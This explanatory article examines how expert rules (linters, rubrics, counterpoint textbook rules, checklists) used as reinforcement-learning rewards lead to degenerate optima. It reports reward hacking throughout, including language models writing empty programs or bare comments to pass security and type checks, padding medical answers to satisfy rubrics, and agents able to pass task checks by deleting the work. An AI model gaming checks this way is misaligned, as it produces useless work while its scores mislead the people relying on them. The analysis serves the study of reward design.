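# Codified expert rules as reward functions and their degenerate optima

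## What does it mean to use an expert's rules as a reward?

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe early experiments in which they rewarded a language model only for code that passed automatic checks for security flaws and similar defects. The model learned to write empty programs or bare comments, which scored well but did nothing.

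A reward is the number that a training procedure assigns to an output and tries to raise. In a rule reward, a program, or a model that reads the rules, computes this number from a written set of expert rules. Yao and colleagues used professional rules about safe code, and engineers have built other rule rewards from counterpoint textbooks, grammar checks, style guides and professional checklists. Most of these rules are sound, in that good work usually obeys them. But training searches for whatever scores highest, and poor work can get the highest score. Poor work that does so is called a degenerate optimum. Researchers use the broader term reward hacking for raising a reward without serving its purpose.

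### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A music generator can do the same with notes, and a code generator is a language model that writes programs. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, and training changes how likely each output is.

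The policy produces several outputs for one prompt, a scoring procedure gives each output a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process then repeats with the slightly changed policy. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model usually gets one reward for a whole response. A low score therefore doesn't identify which sentence was at fault.

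*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, gives concrete numbers. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r* with those of its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive *A* raises the probability of that answer and a negative one lowers it. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each of the four gets roughly +1.73 and each of the twelve roughly −0.58. Even a bad answer can become more probable if its reward is above the group's mean. If all 16 earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. In this basic form of training, the policy receives only these numbers, without the rules behind the reward or the reasons for those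 rules.

The checker is the program or model that decides whether an output satisfies a rule. The reference model is a frozen model that learned from human examples, often a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and it serves as a standard for ordinary work. Trainers commonly reduce the reward by a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from the reference model's.

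### From rulebook to number

Computers followed experts' rules long before anyone used those rules as rewards. Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet (2017), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*, describe the *Illiac Suite* of 1957 as the first score composed by computer. Its makers generated material at random and filtered it with rules. In the 1980s, Ebcioğlu's program CHORAL used more than 350 handcrafted rules to write four-part chorales in the style of Bach. Later systems learned a style from a collection of scores instead. Briot and colleagues see generality as the advantage of this approach, since one system can then serve many genres.

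A model usually learns from examples first and then from the rule reward. Using the rules as a reward gives them more influence than using them as a filter, because a reward changes the generator over thousands of updates toward producing whatever passes, while a filter only discards bad candidates.

The rules may be written as textbook guidance, software checks or formulas. In 2016, Magenta, Google's research project on machine-made music, drew the rules for a melody generator partly from Robert Gauldin's textbook of eighteenth-century counterpoint. In programming, much of the codifying has already been done in linters, programs that inspect source code without running it and flag suspect passages. Yao and colleagues used MyPy, which checks the type annotations in Python code (labels stating whether a value is a number, text and so on). They also wrote a security detector that traces whether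 a user's input can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without being cleaned. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) bases its security reward on the findings of Bandit, an existing security linter. Readability formulas score a passage on features such as word and sentence length.

Expert rules can also be written as plain-language checklists, usually checked by another language model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) broke a policy on refusing dangerous requests into yes-or-no statements and had a model estimate the probability that each was true of a given answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Half of its ten criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and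 period), and half are looser principles, such as engaging language. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) give the basic formula for such rewards, which multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds up the results.

Nearly all of these rules are prohibitions, which bar something from the output; presence requirements, which require something to appear in it; or graded scores, which rate the work on a scale. In the table, the music rules come from Magenta, the prose rules from Mu and colleagues' policy for refusals, and the first two code rules from Yao and colleagues. The third code rule is the overall score that the Python linter Pylint gives a program.

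| Field | Prohibition | Presence requirement | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | No tone more than four times in a row without a rest or a held note | The tonic, the home note of the key, as first note | Points for each melodic interval, with an emphasis on small steps |
| Prose | No language that criticises the user's morals | A short apology in a refusal | 7 for an ideal refusal, minus 1 for each bad quality; 1 if it contains forbidden content |
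| Code | No unused code | Type annotations on functions | A mark based on the number and severity of warnings |
| Law | No full Social Security number in a US federal court filing | The data controller's identity in an EU privacy notice | The Flesch readability score of an insurance policy, for which several US states set a minimum |

The borders between kinds of rules depend on wording. A file without functions satisfies "Every function has a type annotation", even though the rule reads like a presence requirement. A response can satisfy "The response names five artefacts" only by naming them. The reward also depends on how the designer turns verdicts into numbers. Yao and colleagues' quality reward is 1 if the detector finds no defects and 0 otherwise, so a program with one missing annotation scores the same as a program with twenty.

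### Why people use rules, and what else can set the reward

The plainest reason to use rules as a reward is cost. Training R1-Zero, the first of the models in *DeepSeek-R1*, took 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers, and every one needed a score. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a judgement by a strong AI model at less than a cent. At a dollar each, human judgements for that one run would have cost over five million dollars. Training would also have had to wait for the graders, whereas a linter needs only a moment of computing time.

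Rules are also readable. When a score drops, an engineer can look up which rule failed, and when policy changes, someone can edit the rule. Mu and colleagues describe two problems with using human labels instead. Some of their annotators, ranking replies to people who had mentioned self-harm, favoured the ones that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Their first model trained on human safety labels also refused every harmless request in the test set. Because of a gap in the labelling instructions, only a third of the data on harmless requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, and the researchers had to repair the data and train again. For the rule-based version, they needed 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the checker's prompts, and fitting the weights of the rules took a couple of minutes on a laptop. Sparrow, an earlier chatbot project that also used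 written rules but had people judge the violations, collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

So the claims of "no human labels" and consistency are strictly true only of rules that a program can check. A linter returns the same result on the same file every time. A language model checking a rule is less dependable, and how much less depends heavily on its size. The largest checker that Mu and colleagues tried agreed with the human labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

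The main alternative is a learned reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a neural network trains on many such choices until it can predict them. Its prediction becomes the reward. This method can capture qualities that nobody has managed to write down, so developers rely on it for conversation and creative writing. However, its scores come without reasons, and policies learn to exploit them too. DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of their reasoning training because they had seen reward hacking in large runs and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation. In a later stage, they added a preference-based reward to make the model more helpful in general, but used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps to limit reward hacking.

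An outcome check tests whether a piece of work does what it was meant to do. The standard example is a unit test, which runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Outcome checks are possible only when someone can state the right answer in advance, as they can for a sorting routine but not for a piece of music.

A temperature converter in Yao and colleagues' paper shows how far these signals can diverge. Its code labels the temperature as text when it should be a number, and has no label for the function's result. MyPy flags both faults. Python ignores such labels when it runs a program, so the converter would still pass a unit test that supplies 100 degrees Celsius and expects 212 Fahrenheit. An empty file would fail that test, but MyPy would find nothing to flag. A person comparing two versions of the converter might care most about which was easier to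 follow, which neither MyPy nor the unit test measures.

The literature does not clearly separate rules from outcomes. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that "rule-based rewards" are also called "verifiable rewards", and the term covers both of the rewards that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, which is a rule about how the work should look. The accuracy reward came from an answer key or a set of test cases. The distinction matters for claims about safety from hacking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but its examples are mathematics problems with a fixed answer and programming problems with test cases. Yao and colleagues' empty programs show that the description does not apply to a linter.

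### Rules for people who are already trying

Experts wrote most of these rules to teach beginners or to catch slips, not to be optimised, so they could assume that the person using them was already trying to do the job. A counterpoint student who learns not to repeat a note five times is already trying to write a melody. A programmer who runs a linter has a program to finish, and has users or a manager who will complain if the program does nothing. Pylint's developers openly rely on the programmer's judgement, telling users in the documentation that the output is "not to be taken as gospel" and that the tool may flag things they have done conscientiously.

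In that setting, the rules work well as evidence. Among the programs people submit, a clean linter report suggests some care, because hardly anyone submits an empty file just to get a clean report. The rules also work at the start of reinforcement learning. The policy has learned by imitating human work, so its outputs resemble human attempts at the task, and the rules can sort the better ones from the worse. Each update then shifts the policy toward whatever scored well, whether or not a person attempting the task would have written it.

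Some designers of rule-based rewards have allowed for the rules being incomplete. Mu and colleagues doubt that rules alone would be enough for something like a high-quality essay. They suggest using a rule for a narrow instruction, such as a ban on slang, and human preferences for overall coherence. Magenta's researchers did not claim that their musical rules were exhaustive or necessary for good composition. They also worried that the network might learn a simple tune that exploited the rules, so they based part of the reward on how probable each note was under the original network, which had learned from real songs.

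## Why does maximising necessary conditions produce poor work?

A condition is necessary if all good work meets it, and sufficient if only good work does. Four equal sides are necessary for a square but not sufficient, because every rhombus has them. Most expert rules are at best necessary. For example, a good report is free of spelling mistakes, but so are many bad ones.

Let *G* be the set of good outputs for some task and *R* the set of outputs that satisfy every rule. If each rule is necessary, *G* lies entirely inside *R*, but the rest of *R* can be far larger than *G*. For a Python linter, *R* includes many well-made programs, but also the empty file, a file of comments and a tidy program for some other task. If every output in *R* earns 1 and every other output earns 0, a good program and the empty file earn the same reward. The policy's final position in *R* then depends largely on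 which outputs it can produce most reliably, and those are often poor.

### Rules that good work breaks

Often *G* does not even lie inside *R*. Dickens opens *Bleak House* with the one-word sentence "London.", which breaks the usual rule against sentence fragments. Such exceptions add up as the list of rules grows. Suppose that 95% of good work obeys each of ten rules, and that exceptions to different rules occur independently. Then only about 60% of good work (0.95^10) obeys all ten. An all-or-nothing reward gives the other 40% a score of zero, the same as the worst work.

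Medical rubrics offer some evidence of this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores a small language model's answers to health questions on detailed criteria written for each conversation, and again on criteria that a group of physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Before any rubric training, the model scored 26.6 out of 100 on the detailed criteria but 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Answers that missed most of the detailed criteria therefore often got the main decision right, which suggests that many of those criteria were not necessary for an appropriate answer. The evidence is indirect, since answers that score 54.1 still have many faults.

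### Three sources of failure

A reward can diverge from the quality of the work because the rules omit a condition that matters, the checker misjudges the work, or good work breaks a rule.

The empty program is an example of a missing condition, since no linter rule checks whether the program does its task. Shan and Shao similarly describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a point estimate. A rubric is one estimate of what matters in an answer, and training fits the policy to that estimate, including its omissions.

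Checkers can misjudge even when the rule is sound. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, study the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. One check was meant to enforce the rule that every cited legal case must exist. It looked for citations using a pattern built from its own reference list of genuine ones. An invented case in an unknown law report did not match the pattern, so the check let it through without examining it.

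In formal verification, engineers prove that a chip or program meets a written specification. They say a specification underconstrains the design if it leaves something out and overconstrains it if it requires too much. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) describes ways to detect specifications that omit an important property or impose no requirements.

Two comparisons can help show whether the checker or the rules are at fault. If a more careful checker applies the same rules to the same output and reaches a different verdict, the original checker was probably wrong. If the verdict stands but an expert who ignores the rules disagrees with it, the rules are probably at fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using strong language models as the experts, and found both checker errors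 and rubric omissions. The remedy depends on the fault, because a better checker corrects misjudgements but cannot add a missing condition, and it enforces a bad rule more strictly.

### Emptiness and padding

Prohibitions can reward deleting too much, and presence requirements can reward adding too much. Deleting one line of code can create a new fault, such as a reference to a variable that no longer exists, but deleting every line leaves nothing that could violate a prohibition, so an empty output passes them all. Under presence requirements, adding text never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, because the existing text is still there.

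An output satisfies a prohibition vacuously when it contains nothing the prohibition could apply to. Verification engineers knew of this problem long before language models. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of the specification "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which a system satisfies if it never sends a request. They cite researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. The engineers were trying to build working chips, so vacuous passes arise even without an optimiser searching for them.

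Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, shows the same thing in reinforcement learning. In the grid game FrozenLake, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. Bacchiani adds a rule that an agent entering an activation square must later visit a reset square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One enters the activation square and then visits the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the whole specification and earn the same reward. To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether each route would still pass if the reset square were impossible to visit. The second route would, so the reset rule played no part in its success.

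By the same test, the rule about type annotations does not affect an empty file's clean report. The shortcut in FrozenLake is harmless because the specification separately requires the agent to reach the goal, but linter rules contain no comparable requirement.

Reviewers can easily overlook vacuous passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a tool that damages or deletes a piece of work and then tests whether the check still passes. The tool found 47 checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks that could pass when the work was missing, all of which had already been approved in review and shipped. An agent could pass such a check on its first attempt by deleting the file it was meant to repair.

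Maximising requirements that something be present leads to padding, and rubrics are particularly prone to this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items rewarding the presence of something, while 8.6% went to items penalising errors or unwanted content. They attribute the imbalance to how hard it is to list faults in advance. An expert can name the facts an answer about a drug should contain, but not every way the answer could mislead, ramble or overstate its case.

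When the reward is a weighted sum, each criterion is worth a fixed amount however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to drink water. Both can earn the same credit, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack. The model can therefore make up for missing the harder criterion by adding easy advice.

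The researchers measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the average change in reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could lose its central advice, add one medical term and still score higher. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the needless test and the deletion are too small to distinguish from noise.

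A list that combines requirements and prohibitions doesn't necessarily balance them. If the rules require ten terms and forbid various faults, the safest answer contains the ten terms and as little else as possible.

### Fifty sentences and one sentence

Even a policy that never produces the empty output can gain by writing less. Suppose that each sentence breaks some rule with probability 2%, independently of the others, and that a text earns a reward of 1 if it has no violations and 0 otherwise. A fifty-sentence essay passes with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, while a single sentence passes with probability 98%. Cutting the essay to one sentence therefore nearly triples the expected reward. To reach 98% at full length, the policy would have to reduce its error rate from 2% to about 0.04% per sentence.

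DeepSeek's formula turns this difference into a training signal by comparing each answer's reward with those of its group. Suppose a group contains eight long essays and eight one-sentence answers, and three of the essays and all of the short answers pass. The mean reward is 11/16, and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each passing answer gets an adjustment of about +0.67 and each failing one about −1.48, so the short answers average +0.67 and the long essays −0.67. The three passing essays also become more probable, but the policy can learn to write shorter answers much more easily than it can learn what those three had in common.

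Counting violations per sentence removes the advantage of brevity, because the expected rate is then 2% at every length, but it rewards the policy for writing only the safest kinds of sentence. Suppose that short, plain statements break a rule 0.1% of the time and sentences with several clauses 3.9% of the time. A text with equal numbers of each averages 2%, while one made only of plain statements averages 0.1%. If the policy finds one sentence that the checker always passes, it can achieve a rate of zero by repeating that sentence fifty times, and any variation would risk a violation without improving the score. The designer also has to choose a score for the empty text, because its rate would be zero divided by zero.

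Giving a point for every clean sentence produces padding, because each extra sentence adds 0.98 points on average and the policy can keep raising its expected reward by writing more. All three formulas use the same rules and checker, but each has a different degenerate optimum.

### What happens to the attributes nobody mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete rewards. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a machine a reward that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. The main assumptions are:

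- The person's utility *U* rises continuously with every attribute, so more of each is always better.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is a continuous function that rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's reward rises with every mentioned attribute and ignores the others.
- The machine goes on optimising until the reward reaches its highest possible value, or without end if there is none.

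If an unmentioned attribute is above its floor in any possible state, lowering it by a small amount ε reduces *C*, which leaves room to raise a mentioned attribute by some small amount δ. The new state is still possible and earns a higher reward, so the old one was not optimal. Therefore, if the process settles at all, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four draw on users' limited attention, and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. The best possible state sets each value to 5, for a total utility of 20. Suppose the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, and no value can go below zero. It raises those two to about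 7.07 each and drives diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, overall utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four attributes the reward includes.

Settling at the floor is disastrous only under certain conditions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify in their main theorem. For any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually pushes the person below it, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when the possible states above any given utility level form a compact set (closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical reason. As a mentioned attribute grows, each further unit of resource spent on it adds less utility, while the machine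 keeps taking resources from attributes where they would add more.

Real rule sets violate several of these assumptions, and most of the violations make the outcome milder. In the model, the reward keeps rising with the mentioned attributes. A pass-or-fail rule adds no further reward once the output passes, so the pressure to take resources from elsewhere can stop. In practice the pressure often continues, because policies seldom pass every time and long rubrics leave many points unearned. For example, the medical model still scored only 32.1 on the detailed criteria after rubric training.

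It is also uncertain whether the attributes compete for resources. A reader's attention is limited, so padding leaves less of it for the main advice. But a program can be both correctly typed and correct, and a policy that is still learning may improve at both together. The theorem's severe losses also require attributes that can fall very far, whereas a worthless essay usually does no harm beyond wasting the reader's time.

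In other respects the model is too optimistic. It assumes that the machine measures the mentioned attributes correctly and that more of each is always good, which rules out mistaken checkers and rules that good work breaks. The theorem also doesn't explain the empty program very well. The program's usefulness did fall to its minimum in Yao and colleagues' early runs, but this happened because deleting everything was the easiest way to avoid type errors, not because avoiding them required the resources that had gone into usefulness.

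Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a more moderate result from a fixed budget of effort. They assume that the policy responds partly to the reward and partly to the true goal, and that returns to effort diminish. The policy then generally spends too little effort on the qualities that the evaluation omits, but it need not abandon them. The model builds on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who proved that employees move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that developers can correct. That conclusion depends on the fixed budget and gives little information about the size of the distortion, since a small shift of effort and an empty program would both count.

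### How much can a list leave out?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an incomplete reward could lead training astray at all. They call the reward that training uses a proxy and compare it with a true reward that measures what people want. The pair is hackable if two policies exist such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. If *J* stands for a policy's average reward, policies π and π′ must satisfy

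*J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′)

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one, although it sometimes ranks them equal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are acceptable if everything left out matters less in total than any single item on the list.

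Few rule lists come close to meeting this condition. A linter's list does not meet it, because whether a program works matters more than any one linter warning.

A longer list of rules can be worse than a shorter one. Suppose that working correctly is worth 5 to a program's users, clear structure 1 and tidy variable names 0.5, and that a program can have any combination of the three. A reward for correctness alone is unhackable, since a correct program is always worth more than an incorrect one. If the reward also gives 0.5 for tidy names, a correct program with tidy names and a muddled structure outscores a correct program with a clear structure and untidy names, although users would prefer the second. The new rule is sound and has the right weight, but the list still omits clear structure, which matters more to users than tidy names.

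These examples compare single, definite choices. The condition for a proxy to be unhackable is much stricter for policies that choose at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

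A checklist that never ranks a worse answer above a better one can still rank a worse policy above a better one when a policy's answers vary randomly. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 3, a decent one 2 and a terrible one 0, and a strict checklist gives 1 to the excellent answer and 0 to the other two. A policy that always gives the decent answer has a true value of 2 and a checklist score of 0. A policy that gives the excellent answer half the time and the terrible one half the time has a lower true value, 1.5, but a higher checklist score, 0.5.

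By this definition, practically every partial rule list is hackable when the policy is a language model. One badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never encounter either of them. However, Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more practical definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a rule list may misrank many outputs and still be usable, as long as maximising it makes the work no worse than the reference policy's.

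### Why the same rules are safer as a filter

A rule only has to correlate with quality on ordinary work to be useful as a filter. Suppose programmers submit 1,000 programs, of which 400 are good. All the good programs pass the linter, and so do 200 of the poor ones. Discarding the programs that fail raises the proportion of good ones from 40% to 67%. If one of the 200 poor programs that pass is an empty file, it is only one of the 600 programs left.

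A filter that keeps a fraction *q* of the outputs can make any given output at most 1/*q* times as common as it was. Here *q* is 0.6, so the limit is about 1.7 times. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), uses the same principle. It chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of the actions in an ordinary distribution, rather than taking the highest-scoring one, so no action can become more than ten times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with choosing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected every apple. The method would not offer this protection if many of the apples were rotten.

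Training on the rules is like repeatedly filtering a policy's texts and retraining it on those that pass. Suppose the policy that makes a mistake in 2% of its sentences writes one single-sentence text in every 10,000, and the rest have fifty sentences. Filtering once for clean texts raises the share of single sentences to only about 2.7 in 10,000. But if the policy is retrained to reproduce the mix of lengths that survived, and its new texts are filtered again, the ratio of short texts to long ones grows by a factor of 2.7 each round. If the error rate stays at 2%, single sentences make up two-thirds of the output after ten rounds and more than 99% after fifteen. Real training changes the policy less at each step and may also reduce its error rate, but it can run for thousands of steps.

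Filters discard good work that breaks a rule, and a very selective filter starts to behave like a maximiser. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with reward hacking in systems that generate *N* drafts and keep the one with the highest score. It also shows that selection improves the result slowly. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *N* drafts is on average at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations better than the mean. This limit is about 3.0 for 100 drafts and 4.3 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many drafts raises it by less than half. Training, by contrast, can move the whole distribution, including to outputs that would almost never have appeared among the original drafts.

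## What happened when music theory and chemists' rules were made the reward?

Magenta's melody generator was an early test of how far a reward based on rules can move a network away from the music it learned to imitate. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reports that experiment in full, along with a second in which the network generated molecules.

A small neural network was first trained to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. At each step it chose one of 38 events: 36 pitches and two instructions, to end the current note or to change nothing. It predicted notes in held-out songs with 92% accuracy, but its own melodies were dull and tended to get stuck. Overlong runs of the same pitch made up 63.3% of the notes it wrote.

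The researchers then wrote nine rules, drawing largely on Gauldin's counterpoint textbook. As Magenta's post defines them, a melody should:

- stay in one key
- begin on the tonic, and return to it on the first note of the final bar
- not repeat a tone more than four times in a row, unless a rest or a held note intervenes
- move mostly by small steps, with some larger harmonious intervals, and avoid awkward intervals and jumps of more than an octave
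- follow a large leap with movement in the opposite direction
- reach its highest note only once, and likewise its lowest
- not closely resemble itself at a distance of one, two or three beats
- contain motifs, which the program defines as bars with at least three different notes
- repeat motifs that it has already introduced

The rewards for these rules differed greatly in size. The network lost 100 points each time it over-repeated a note, but a unique highest or lowest note earned only 3 points, at the end of the melody. The rest of the reward was for notes that were probable under the original network. The researchers considered this part crucial because the rules were only "an incomplete measure of task success".

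### What the rules changed

Jaques and colleagues trained three versions of the network, called Q, Ψ and G after their learning algorithms, then generated 100,000 melodies from each and from the original.

| Measure | Goal | Original | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in overlong repetitions | Lower | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | Lower | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
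| Melodies starting on the tonic | Higher | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Leaps resolved | Higher | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | Higher | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | Higher | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Notes in motifs | Higher | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in repeated motifs | Higher | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

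Over-repetition, which carried the heavy penalty, almost vanished. Unique highest notes became rarer in all three versions, although they were rewarded. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the reward was small, and the penalty for one over-repeated note did equal the reward for 33 unique highest notes. The delay before the reward probably made matters worse. Their algorithm halves the value of a reward for every step between a decision and the reward, so a high note played ten steps before the end would have earned only about 0.003 of the 3 points.

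All three versions also used notes outside the key more often than the original network, which had hardly ever done so. Points for following the other rules could more than offset these errors.

The program defines a motif generously. Almost any bar with some movement contains the three different notes required, so the jump from 5.9% to about 75% mainly shows that the bars had become more varied. Composers usually call a group of notes a motif because it recurs, and only about one note in a thousand belonged to a motif that recurred.

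### The melodies nobody heard

Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the rules alone, without any reward for probable notes, and measured how probable its melodies were under the original network. The average log-probability per note fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or one in 38. A network that treated all 38 possible events as equally likely would have given the melodies almost the same score.

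The figure measures how far the rules-only network's melodies had moved from ordinary songs. A melody can be far from ordinary songs without being bad, so the figure can't show how these sounded. It also doesn't mean that the network played at random. Random notes would probably score even lower, because the original network gives some events probabilities close to zero, and these drag down an average of logarithms.

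The listening study also does not establish that the rules-only melodies were poor music, because no listener judged them. Jaques and colleagues collected 192 ratings on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where participants rated which of two melodies they preferred. The melodies came from the original network, Q, Ψ and G.

The study does provide evidence that rules can help. Listeners significantly preferred all three retrained versions to the original network, and they preferred Q and Ψ to G, which of the three had stayed closest to the original network's probabilities and followed the rules least consistently.

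But the original network was easy to beat, because most of its notes belonged to overlong repetitions. The researchers had also tuned the reward by ear before the listening study began, keeping reward sizes that gave pleasant melodies and choosing the balance between rules and probability that sounded best to them.

### Bach2Bach

*Bach2Bach* (Kotecha, 2018) applied the same method to music with several notes sounding at once, starting from a network trained on a small set of Bach's fugues. The rules came from several textbooks, including those by Rimsky-Korsakov, Schoenberg and Tchaikovsky. Kotecha looked for principles that appeared in more than one book, applied to composition in general, agreed with the earlier list and could be expressed mathematically. The last criterion excludes advice that requires a musician's judgement.

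The results, based on 1,000 generated pieces per model, were similar. Repeated notes fell from 47.7% to 17.0%, and notes in motifs rose from 3.2% to 49.3%. Notes outside the key rose from 0.4% to 2.7%. Kotecha's discussion lists more unique high and low notes among the improvements, but in the published figures the share of pieces with a unique highest note fell from 42.9% to 34.7%, and the share with a unique lowest note fell from 55.7% to 48.9%.

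Kotecha sent a sample to Joseph Dubiel, a music theorist at Columbia University. Dubiel described a piece that lost direction every few beats, stopped and started without completing any musical idea, and ended at an arbitrary point. He wondered whether the models behind it were "narrowly focused on pitch". Most of the rules concern pitch, and none covers where a phrase should pause, so a piece could satisfy all of them and still have the faults he described.

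One opinion of one sample can't show that the rule reward caused those faults. Dubiel did not compare the piece with what the network produced before rule training. That training lasted only 50,000 steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues followed their models for three million. Networks trained only to predict the next note often wander in the same way, so the rules may have failed to fix a weakness the network already had.

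### Would Bach pass?

Students of harmony have long used Bach's chorales as models, so the chorales can test whether textbook rules are necessary. *HHL with a Coherent Fourier Oracle* (2026), which describes a quantum-computing method for generating melodies with chords, applied its harmony checker to 232 chorales in major keys. The checker rates each move from one chord to the next as strong, acceptable, weak or one to avoid. It put 4.5% of the chorales' 11,885 moves in the last category. In these, Bach goes from the chord on the fifth degree of the scale to the chord on the fourth, which the checker's rules forbid.

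That comes to about 535 forbidden moves, or 2.3 per chorale, so an all-or-nothing reward would score many of the chorales zero. If the forbidden moves were scattered at random among the roughly 51 chord changes in each piece, only about one chorale in ten would contain none. Parallel fifths and octaves, which the best-known rule of part-writing prohibits, also occur in Bach's chorales, though much less often.

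The quantum system's music never contains the forbidden move, because the system's design excludes it. The checker rated 97.1% of its chord changes strong or acceptable, compared with 95.5% of Bach's. The developers warn that this does not mean their music is close to Bach's in quality.

A rule that Bach follows in more than 95% of cases is good evidence about his style, and a reward based on it could improve a network that ignores harmony. But a policy that raises its score from 95.5% to 100% becomes less like Bach, because it must avoid a progression that he used when the context called for it. Older systems allowed for such judgements in other ways. Ebcioğlu's CHORAL, for example, combined its rules with musical heuristics, as *A State-Space Model of Figured-Bass Realization* (2026) notes.

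### Language models and eight musical checks

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, used musical requirements to train general-purpose language models. Each prompt asks for a tune in ABC notation, a plain-text format for melodies, and sets one or more of eight kinds of requirement: key, metre, number of bars, pitch range, last note, permitted note lengths, largest leap and pattern of repeated sections. Programs check whether the tune meets the requirements, and the reward uses no human ratings or learned judge of music.

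On a mixed set of prompts, the small model Qwen3-4B met all of these requirements 16% of the time before training and about 80% after only 300 updates. When Liu and Tang instead used the checkers to pick the best of 64 drafts from the untrained model, the success rate reached only 63.7%.

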